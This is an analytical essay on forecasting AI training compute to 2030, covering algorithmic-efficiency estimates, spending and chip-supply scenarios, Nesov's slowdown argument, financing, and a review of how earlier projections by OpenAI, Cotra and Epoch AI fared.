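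The estimate depends heavily on k. If extra compute improves capability only a little, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, while the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, and including them gave fivefold. But developers rarely disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may have benefited from it. The estimate also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments call into question.

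Tadepalli instead wanted to know how fast the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips could run would grow. This depends on the compute needed to use a model, not to train it. He gives half the weight to a study of the falling price of using open models, which attributes a gain of 3.2-fold a year to better algorithms. He splits the other half equally among the language-model regression, the image-recognition estimate and the part of Gundlach's total that does not depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold a year.

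| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for the same loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gain over an LSTM as budgets grow, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without known distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |
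| Tadepalli | Mixture of training and running costs | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The range for Gundlach's paper covers only the uncertainty in the exponents, so it is much too narrow as an overall interval.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply similar halving times: 8 months for pretraining compute, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and 7½ months for the cost of using open models. Because the estimates measure different things, their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them.

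A forecast depends heavily on which estimate it uses. If catch-up progress is 16-fold a year, another developer could match Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP) two years later with 2e24 FLOP. At 60-fold, it would need 1.4e23 FLOP, and at the older rate of 2.7-fold, 7e25. A regulator worried about small developers copying today's best model should use the catch-up rates, though they are uncertain. The sixfold estimate is more relevant to the leading developers, but gains from distilling older models may inflate it.

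### Does efficiency lower the demand for compute?

Better methods can lower or raise demand for chips. They let developers do the same work with fewer chips, but they also make each chip more useful, which is a reason to buy more. Suppose efficiency triples. If developers respond by using twice as much effective compute, they need a third fewer chips, but if they use five times as much, they need two-thirds more. Demand for chips rises whenever the use of effective compute grows more than efficiency does. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

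Efficiency gains lower demand for compute when the goal is fixed. A company that only wants to match last year's best model needs several times less compute to do so. Efficiency gains can also shrink the leading training runs for a while, as they probably did with GPT-5, though OpenAI's total spending on research computing still increased.

The longer record also points towards rising demand. If efficiency grew threefold a year while frontier training compute grew fivefold, developers' use of effective compute grew 15-fold a year, much faster than its price fell (about 4.5-fold, or 3 × 1.49). This comparison overstates their response to the price, because investors were also putting more money into AI and the market was growing for other reasons. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that efficiency has been reducing demand.

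In January 2025, NVIDIA's shares fell 17% in a day after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's o1 in performance, apparently using much less compute. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips, but the largest buyers kept increasing their spending. Similarly, Tadepalli cites declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of using models at a fixed level of performance, yet OpenAI's computing bill has been tripling annually.

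Algorithmic improvements that save more compute at larger scales give developers a further reason to buy chips, because they increase the benefit of larger runs. For example, a tenfold larger run reduces avoidable loss by 19% with Transformers, compared with 14% with LSTMs. An improvement that saves the same factor at every scale leaves this benefit unchanged.

A forecaster should therefore not subtract efficiency gains from projected spending on compute. The gains would start to reduce demand for compute if better models stopped bringing in more revenue, because developers would then try to spend less on reaching the same capability.

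### If compute for experiments runs short

Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need compute. A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would not have happened if computing had stayed expensive. On this view, researchers discover methods by trial and error and then present them in papers as insights.

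Small experiments are only a partial substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ideas can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Ho thinks that training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, although it worked very well on later models. Researchers without enough compute could easily discard such an idea. If the largest runs grow fivefold in a year but the compute for experiments only doubles, the number of full-scale tests a developer can run falls by 60%.

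More researchers might make up for scarce compute, but the evidence is contradictory. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but about zero when they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models. If labour and compute matter equally, and a developer gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips, research output rises about 4.6-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

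This matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because a developer could then add researchers much faster than it could add chips. Tadepalli's simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in 49% of cases, but his model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't test whether a shortage of compute would prevent the acceleration. Ho considers such an acceleration less likely after seeing the evidence on scale dependence, though he doesn't rule it out.

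A middle case gives a sense of the size of the effect. Tadepalli reports a calculation in which compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and staff the rest. Spending on compute grows 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. Assume that efficiency grows in proportion to the weighted growth of these inputs, in logarithms, and that it currently grows 2.5-fold a year. If only the growth in compute changes, the long-run rates are:

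| Growth in research compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| 3.7× | 2.5× |
| 2× | 1.8× |
| None | 1.25× |

Efficiency would keep improving, but after five years the top and bottom rows would differ by a factor of about 32. The loss would be larger if researchers need full-scale experiments, and smaller if they can learn enough from small ones.

Work on training data may depend less on large training runs. Ho notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale. Developers can filter text or write new practice problems without a frontier-sized run. But they still need large models to generate the best synthetic data, and nobody has measured how far better data can improve models with compute fixed.

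## Combining the factors into a projection

Better algorithms don't make training runs larger, so a projection of training compute can start by multiplying dollars spent by FLOP per dollar. The projection below begins with Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP, July 2025), which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run, and ends in mid-2030. The growth rates are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

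### Three cases from 2025 to 2030

In the fast case, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. In the middle case, spending on the largest run grows 2.2-fold a year for three years and 1.3-fold a year for the next two, while price-performance improves 1.45-fold a year throughout. In the slow case, spending stays flat and only price-performance improves.

- Fast: 5^5 = 3,125, and 5e26 × 3,125 = 1.6e30 FLOP
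- Middle: spending grows 2.2^3 × 1.3^2 = 18-fold and price-performance 1.45^5 = 6.4-fold, so 5e26 × 18 × 6.4 = 5.8e28 FLOP
- Slow: 5e26 × 6.4 = 3.2e27 FLOP

| Middle of | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5e26 | 5e26 | 5e26 |
| 2026 | 2.5e27 | 1.6e27 | 7.3e26 |
| 2027 | 1.3e28 | 5.1e27 | 1.1e27 |
| 2028 | 6.3e28 | 1.6e28 | 1.5e27 |
| 2029 | 3.1e29 | 3.1e28 | 2.2e27 |
| 2030 | 1.6e30 | 5.8e28 | 3.2e27 |

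The projection's 2.2-fold yearly growth in spending is roughly the threefold yearly growth in training costs divided by 1.4 (3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.1), assuming runs stop getting 1.4 times longer each year. If costs instead triple every year until the end of 2027 and then grow 1.3-fold a year, the result is 9.6e28 FLOP rather than 5.8e28. The middle case also assumes that price-performance improves 1.45-fold a year, above the central guess of 1.3. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of 1.7, so the middle case implicitly includes a one-time gain of that size, for instance from 4-bit training or lower supplier margins.

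Converting the results back into dollars is a useful check. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so the middle case ends with a $9 billion training run. The fast case ends with a $244 billion run, more than Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation formula, a 90-day run at that price needs about $3 trillion of hardware, and a nine-month run needs about $1 trillion.

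The three cases already differ by November 2026, when they give 4.3e27, 2.3e27 and 8e26 FLOP, so one well-documented run from this period would narrow the range considerably. The projection should then start from that run and its date instead of from Grok 4.

### Which input moves the result most

Changing one input of the middle case at a time gives:

| Input | Middle value | Range tried | Result in mid-2030 (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
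|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending until mid-2028 | 2.2× | 1.5–3× | 1.8e28–1.5e29 | 8 |
| Yearly growth in spending after mid-2028 | 1.3× | 1–2.2× | 3.4e28–1.7e29 | 4.8 |
| Yearly growth in price-performance | 1.45× | 1.2–1.5× | 2.2e28–6.8e28 | 3.1 |
| Year in which spending growth drops | 2028 | 2027–2029 | 3.4e28–9.8e28 | 2.9 |

Spending adds the most uncertainty to the projection. Varying both of its growth rates together changes the result by a factor of 39, compared with 3 for price-performance, because future spending is hard to predict. An error of a given size matters more in price-performance, since it compounds for all five years. If the yearly growth factor for price-performance is 10% too high, the result is 61% too high, whereas the same error in early spending growth makes it 33% too high. But a forecaster should still work on the spending estimate first, because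 its plausible range is so much wider.

### Adding algorithmic efficiency

A projection of effective compute also needs a range for algorithmic efficiency. The studies cited in *GATE* estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Over five years, that amounts to 3.75 to 6.7 halvings, or a 13-fold to 102-fold gain in efficiency.

| Case | Training compute in mid-2030 | Effective compute, slow algorithms | Effective compute, fast algorithms |
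|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.6e30 | 2.1e31 | 1.6e32 |
| Middle | 5.8e28 | 7.8e29 | 5.9e30 |
| Slow | 3.2e27 | 4.3e28 | 3.3e29 |

The fast and slow cases differ by a factor of about 490 in training compute. In effective compute, the highest figure in the table is about 3,700 times the lowest, and even that range is probably too narrow. Epoch's study of run lengths used a range of twofold to sixfold a year for algorithmic progress, which compounds to between 32-fold and 7,800-fold over five years. With that range, the highest effective compute is more than 100,000 times the lowest, and uncertainty about algorithms is almost as large as uncertainty about money and chips.

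### The supply ceiling

The world's supply of chips also limits the fast case. If the computing power used by the largest run grows fivefold a year and the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new computing power doubles every year. A share of 2% in 2025 would reach 64% in 2030 and an impossible 128% in 2031.

Two per cent is a reasonable starting share. At 40% utilisation, Grok 4 would have needed about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies 11 or 12 million by the middle of the year. The run therefore used between 1% and 2% of the stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so projections based on stock and on sales will be similar.

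Longer training runs only delay reaching the ceiling. If runs became 2.25 times longer, the share in 2030 would be 28% instead of 64%, but it would keep doubling from that lower level.

A forecaster can include the ceiling by capping the share of the world's computing power that one run can use. Suppose the cap is 10%, which is about the share OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The fast case reaches this cap in late 2027 and can grow only 2.5-fold a year afterwards, so it ends at 5e26 × 2.5^5 × 5 = 2.4e29 FLOP, less than a sixth of the original figure. A 20% cap would double that result. The middle case never exceeds about 4%, although chip sales would probably also slow if spending on the largest runs slowed.

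OpenAI's own plans provide a second check. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it has 12 gigawatts and chips keep improving as they have recently, OpenAI would have around 20 million H100-equivalents. A six-month training run in mid-2028 would use about half of them in the fast case and 13% in the middle case. The middle figure is close to the roughly 10% that large runs have usually needed.

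The world's computing power would keep growing for a while even if spending stayed flat, because companies would add chips faster than old ones wore out. *GATE* uses a depreciation rate of about 30% a year. At that rate, if the world kept adding 13 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the number it added in 2025, the stock would grow to around 44 million before levelling off, more than twice its size at the end of 2025. Better chips would raise it further, so the slow case is closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

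### Nesov's argument for a long slowdown

What happens when spending stops growing is the subject of an essay by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong. In *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), he compares the largest training systems of successive generations:

| Year | Training system | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 | – |
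| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5e22 | $140 billion |

Computing power grew about 160-fold in the first four years, or 3.55-fold a year. From 2024 to 2026, the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year and price-performance about 1.4-fold. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible. Continuing the trend to 2030 would require $770 billion, which he doubts anyone would pay unless AI had become far more capable.

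If spending stops rising at $140 billion, computing power grows only through the 1.4-fold annual gain in price-performance. From 2022 to 2028 the computing power of the largest system would have grown about 2,000-fold. Repeating that growth at 1.4-fold a year would take ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4), or about 22 years, until around 2050. It would still take 19 years at 1.5-fold a year, and 29 years at 1.3-fold.

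Nesov also expects the later compute to help less, because natural text will run short. A run of 5e28 FLOP on a very sparse mixture-of-experts model would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering.

### Replies on margins and chip production

One commenter replied that competition would remove most of NVIDIA's profit margin and reduce the cost of data centres by 30–60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving is worth only 2.8 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. A quick saving would also speed up scaling before 2030 and make the later slowdown look sharper. He later estimated that NVIDIA's margin was only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, so removing all of it would be worth less than a year of growth.

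Another commenter started from the supply of chips instead of money. Compute then depends on chip performance per square millimetre, the chip area that factories produce, the share of that area used in one run and the length of the run. In the near term, the commenter expected performance to grow 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold and the share 1.5-fold, for a total of about 3.4-fold, close to Nesov's rate. After a slowdown in investment, the share would stop rising, but production could still grow 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold.

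Nesov did not accept that global chip production determines what one company can afford, but he agreed that the largest companies would get richer over two decades. The biggest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. From this comparison, he allowed for spending on the largest training system to grow about 1.1-fold a year. Combined with 1.4-fold annual growth in price-performance, this means training compute grows roughly 1.55-fold a year. The two methods then agree, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045 instead of 2050. Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower level, so the 1.55-fold rate is only an average.

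A contrary objection is that price-performance could improve much more slowly than 1.4-fold a year. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so if sales stop growing, research budgets may stop growing too. Nesov conceded that this would deepen the slowdown, but added that semiconductor research takes many years to produce results, so the 2030s might still benefit from money spent in this decade.

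The replies change the estimated length of the slowdown by a few years, but when funding stops growing is a much larger uncertainty. Nesov's scenario applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and he did not especially expect that. In 2025 he suggested that without much better AI, a winning company might settle at around $100 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue run rate was already about two-thirds of that by July 2026.

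Borrowing has also been easier than one might have expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing for Anthropic, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google TPUs that Anthropic will lease and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected part, which is also lower in priority for repayment.

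Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about 2029, because so much of the lending depends on guarantees from suppliers, who would face losses on many deals at once if demand fell. The participants hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028, which would test the guarantees much more severely.

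### Mistakes in combining the factors

A projection can be wrong even when each input is sound, for example if it counts run length twice. Spending in the middle case already includes the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length, so adding that growth again would multiply the result by 5.4 and give 3.1e29 FLOP.

Another mistake is to treat linked factors as independent. Suppose two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. If they are independent, a high value of one often offsets a low value of the other, and their product is uncertain by a factor of about 26. If they always move together, it is uncertain by a factor of 100. Many of the inputs here move together. For example, disappointing revenue would reduce spending on the largest run, on experiments and on chip research.

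Faster growth in research compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, which widens the gap between the fast and slow cases. In the previous section's calculation, which gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.9-fold a year if research compute grows fivefold a year, but only 1.5-fold if it grows 1.45-fold. With these rates, and with staff growing equally fast in both cases, effective compute ends up about 13,000 times higher in the fast case than in the slow one. If algorithms progressed at the same rate in both, the gap would be 490-fold.

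Forecasters overestimate growth when they turn one-time gains into yearly rates and extend them. A developer that switches from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic over two years doubles its peak speed, which looks like growth of 1.41-fold a year. Extending that rate to five years gives a 5.7-fold gain, nearly three times the actual doubling. The same error can arise with gains from utilisation, supplier margins and longer training runs. The middle case's price-performance rate of 1.45 already includes one-time gains, so forecasters should not extend it past 2030.

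Lead times limit how much compute money can add by a given date. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI says a cluster of that size typically takes one to two years. New chip factories take another 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to a study cited in *GATE*.

A lengthening delay between spending money and having working chips slows the growth of training compute, while a constant delay only shifts the growth curve later. Suppose the delay is one year in 2025 and two years in 2030. The 2025 run then uses money from 2024 and the 2030 run uses money from 2028, so the budget for runs gets only four years of growth over five years. In the fast case, where spending grows about 3.4-fold a year, the 2030 run would be about 3.4 times smaller than if the delay had stayed at one year.

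Sites already under construction are therefore a good check on projections for the next two years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform 1.2e28 FLOP in 90 days. The training run projected for mid-2028 would take just over four months there in the middle case and 16 months in the fast case. To keep up with the fast case, a developer would need to combine several very large sites or have a bigger one that outsiders have not identified.

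### Models in which spending responds to results

In the projections above, the forecaster chooses how fast spending grows, but *GATE* calculates it. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Spending therefore rises when more compute would automate enough valuable work, and slows otherwise.

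How much automation a given amount of compute brings depends on the effective compute needed to automate every task and on how far below that level automation begins in earnest. Both are very uncertain. If, for illustration, full automation requires 1e35 FLOP and automation begins in earnest five powers of ten lower, no further tasks are automated below 1e30 FLOP. Each tenfold increase above that level then automates another fifth of the initial tasks that were still unautomated at 1e30 FLOP. Under these assumptions, 26–44% of those tasks would be automated by mid-2030 in the fast case, depending on algorithms, and none in the slow case. Automation in the fast case might produce enough income to pay for its enormous training runs, while investors in the slow case would have little reason to spend more.

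*GATE* also makes rapid expansion expensive. With a growth rate r for the stock of chips, an adjustment parameter a and an exponent χ, new computing power costs this many times its ordinary price:

Cost multiple = ((1 + a × r)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × r)

The model uses values of χ above 2. With illustrative values of χ = 2.5 and a = 1, adding chips at a rate of 10% of the stock per year costs 8% more than the ordinary price. Adding them at 100% a year costs 1.9 times the ordinary price, and at 200% it costs 2.9 times. The recent rise in memory prices is an example of this effect. A projection that doubles spending but keeps FLOP per dollar unchanged leaves it out.

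Price-performance in *GATE* depends on research spending as well, much as Nesov's critic argued. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, research budgets have to keep rising to maintain the same yearly gain. Progress also slows as chips approach physical limits.

In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will take, so it can invest heavily before the benefits appear. Real investors don't know this. An optional setting gives the planner uncertain beliefs about the requirement, which it revises as it sees what larger systems can do. This uncertainty can make it invest more cautiously at first.

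The planner has no competitors, lenders or contracts to honour, and the model leaves out the supply of training data. The model is therefore poorly suited to predicting what year bond investors will stop funding AI spending. It is more useful for testing whether a spending path makes economic sense, for example by estimating how much work AI would have to automate by 2030 to justify a $244 billion training run.

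## How published projections have fared

Forecasters have projected training compute since 2018, long enough to check many of their inputs. The best comparison is still Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 and cost about $500 million, because nobody has published a higher estimate since. A projection can reach the right total from wrong inputs if the errors cancel, so each input needs to be checked separately.

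### Total training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero in 2017 used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet in 2012.

OpenAI reasoned that growth in training compute could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but gave no date for when the growth would end.

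The trend broke almost immediately. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the trend line at 1.7e24 FLOP when GPT-3 came out. Extending their line gives:

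| Run | Trend line (FLOP) | Estimated actual (FLOP) | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.7e24 | 3e23 | 6× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.6e27 | 2e25 | 80× |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.6e29 | 5e26 | 900× |

OpenAI's sample was small, and it ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large for its time. In 2022, researchers who looked at more models found that training compute was doubling about every six months, or growing fourfold a year, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives 3.6e26 FLOP in July 2025, not far below the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI was therefore right that exponential growth would continue for years, but its growth rate was much too high.

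Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that training runs growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser later used the rental price of Google's TPUs to estimate when. On the 3.4-month trend, the largest run would cost more than the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.

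Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They were right, and their reasoning did not depend on precise inputs. At that growth rate, a tenfold error in the price or supply of chips moves the limit by only 11 months. But their argument can't be used to predict how fast compute would grow after the break.

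They were too pessimistic about how much training compute could grow. They expected progress to come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from large increases in compute, and they reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models at the time, had used 4,480 GPUs. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 on roughly 24,000. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute of the largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold.

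Their guess about GPT-4 was better. They defined it as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters and calculated that training it would take at least 3.9e25 FLOP, about twice the later estimate. They expected it to cost around $200 million, five times Cottier and colleagues' estimate.

Other forecasters also mistook the slower growth around 2020 for a lasting change. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* described demand for the largest models as apparently slowing. In 2023, Asterisk's most pessimistic case, in which memory bandwidth limits training, had training compute growing only threefold by 2030. Grok-3 exceeded that level in less than two years.

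### Spending on the largest run

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report compared the compute available for training with the computing done by brains to estimate when AI might match human abilities. This estimate depended on future spending, so she projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until it approached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this projection on an estimate of what companies would pay to build an extremely valuable system, rather than on the trend in past costs.

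Grok 4 cost about half her figure for 2025. Her projection also started too high, at $20 million for the end of 2020, compared with about $2 million for GPT-3. She included runs that developers had not made public, which may explain part of that gap. In 2022 she became somewhat less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

Most other forecasters at the time expected much less spending. In the summer of 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, many of whom had strong forecasting records, predicted how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million and the highest was $70 million. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for an estimated $40 million.

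Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 to estimate how fast training costs had grown. They rose about 3.1-fold a year overall, but only about 1.6-fold a year among the largest systems. Epoch's projection applied the slower rate to a starting cost of $380 million in 2025, which it had adjusted partly by judgement.

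| Forecast | Predicted cost of the most expensive run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | About 2× too high |
| Tournament median, 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | Too low by 2022 |
| Epoch AI's adjusted forecast, 2023 | $380 million in 2025 (90% interval $55 million to $1.5 billion) | About 1.3× too low |
| Epoch AI's trend line for large systems, 2023 | $80 million at the start of 2030 | Passed about sixfold in 2025 |

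The last two rows come from the same study. The unadjusted trend line did far worse because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were near its start and made later systems look less extreme. Epoch pointed this out at the time, and added that the costs of the largest systems could not keep growing so much more slowly than those of all systems.

The growth rate in Epoch's adjusted forecast, 1.6-fold a year, is harder to check because no developer has published the cost of a 2026 run. The forecast puts the most expensive run in November 2026 at about $700 million, whereas threefold annual growth from Grok 4 would put it at about $2.2 billion. Costs grew about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, so Epoch's rate already looks too low for the near term. Epoch expected the most expensive run to reach 1% of 2021 US GDP ($233 billion) in 2040. Threefold annual growth would reach that level in 2031,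 but few investors could fund it for that long.

### What the money bought

Cotra projected that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Grok 4's developers got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, 2.5 times as much. At Cotra's projected spending of $1 billion, her figure gives a training run of 4e26 FLOP, close to the 5e26 estimated for Grok 4. She overestimated spending and underestimated FLOP per dollar, and the two errors almost cancelled. Her figures are in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation makes each error about a quarter larger but leaves the projected total FLOP unchanged.

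Lohn and Musser were also too pessimistic about prices, partly because of the number format they used. They calculated that NVIDIA's A100 offered only 5% more computing per dollar than the V100 of 2017, but measured both in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers were already training large models in 16 bits, where the A100 is 2.5 times as fast as the V100. It cost about 19% more per hour on Google Cloud, so a dollar bought about twice as much computing. Lohn and Musser knew that lower precision had sped up training but thought it was close to its practical limits. Developers have since moved to 8 bits and started using 4.

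The opposite error appears in a 2021 essay that argued against the view that the end of Moore's law would soon halt AI scaling. Its author imagined, without giving a date, spending $10 billion on a machine to train one model. A fifth of the money would buy 100,000 silicon wafers at $20,000 each, and each wafer would become one giant chip of the kind Cerebras makes.

Companies have since built machines that cost more than $10 billion, but the money buys much less silicon than the essay assumed. The essay's 100,000 giant chips would have the same area as about 5.8 million H100 dies. The original Colossus had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, $10 billion would have bought about 290,000 chips, a twentieth of the silicon in the imagined machine. Wafers account for about 1% of the price of a system like Colossus, because the price also covers memory, packaging,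 servers, networking and NVIDIA's margin.

The essay's other main example was Tesla's Dojo, a supercomputer design with 120 tiles of 25 dies each. Each die and each tile exchanged data only with its nearest neighbours, which the author took as evidence that developers could connect almost any number of them. At Tesla's stated speed of 3.62e14 FLOP/s per die, the whole machine would match about 1,100 H100s. The author was right that developers could connect far more chips, but GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 all ran on NVIDIA GPUs. The most similar design to succeed is Google's TPUs, which also connect directly to their neighbours.

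The essay was half right about memory. It warned that DRAM was more likely than transistors to hold back scaling in the short term, and in 2026 memory is one of the scarcest parts of an AI chip. The author also thought it almost inevitable that another technology would replace DRAM, but the newest AI chips still use it.

The essay's figures for transistor density look too optimistic. It used an industry roadmap to project about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the density of GPUs when it was written. Blackwell has about 130 million, so density would still have to rise almost eightfold.

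### Algorithmic progress

Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she assumed it would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch later estimated 200%, a tripling each year. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at Epoch's, about 65 times as much.

She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for two reasons. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but they could not do that for a system that did not exist yet. That system might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

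Her estimate would still have been too low without that adjustment. Growth of 1.7-fold a year gives a 13-fold gain over five years, so the evidence she used accounts for a factor of about 18 in the 65-fold gap, and her adjustment for a factor of only about 3.6. AlexNet's performance was by then an easy target, and measuring against easy targets makes progress look slow.

Cotra's rate would be too low under either later estimate, but the size of the error depends on which one is right. If efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, as the experiments with small Transformers and LSTMs suggest, the gap over five years would be 11-fold instead of 65-fold. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and one critic complained that she had put her effort into the wrong parts.

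She and Tom Davidson, who built a later version of the model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch's data. They had also left out growth in run length, but algorithms explain most of the difference. When another forecaster put Epoch's rates into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date assumes that those rates will continue and that the model is right about how much compute human-level AI requires. Both assumptions are still untested.

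### Projections that run to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether growth of about fourfold a year could continue until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, after estimating the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
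| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. It calculated that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer runs by three. The run would therefore need about 200 times the 27 megawatts used for Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

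Training compute has so far kept up with growth of fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the largest run would have used 1.6e26 FLOP a year later, and Grok 4 used three times that. To reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute must now grow threefold a year from Grok 4. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 1e28 FLOP in nine months, which already matches the low end of Epoch's range for a single campus in 2030.

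The chip estimate also looks attainable. In Epoch's central case, one training run uses 100 million H100-equivalents. If the number added annually doubles every year from roughly 13 million in 2025, the world will have about 410 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about a quarter of them. Memory could prevent such growth. There is not enough evidence yet to assess the data limit, whose low end is below 2e29 FLOP.

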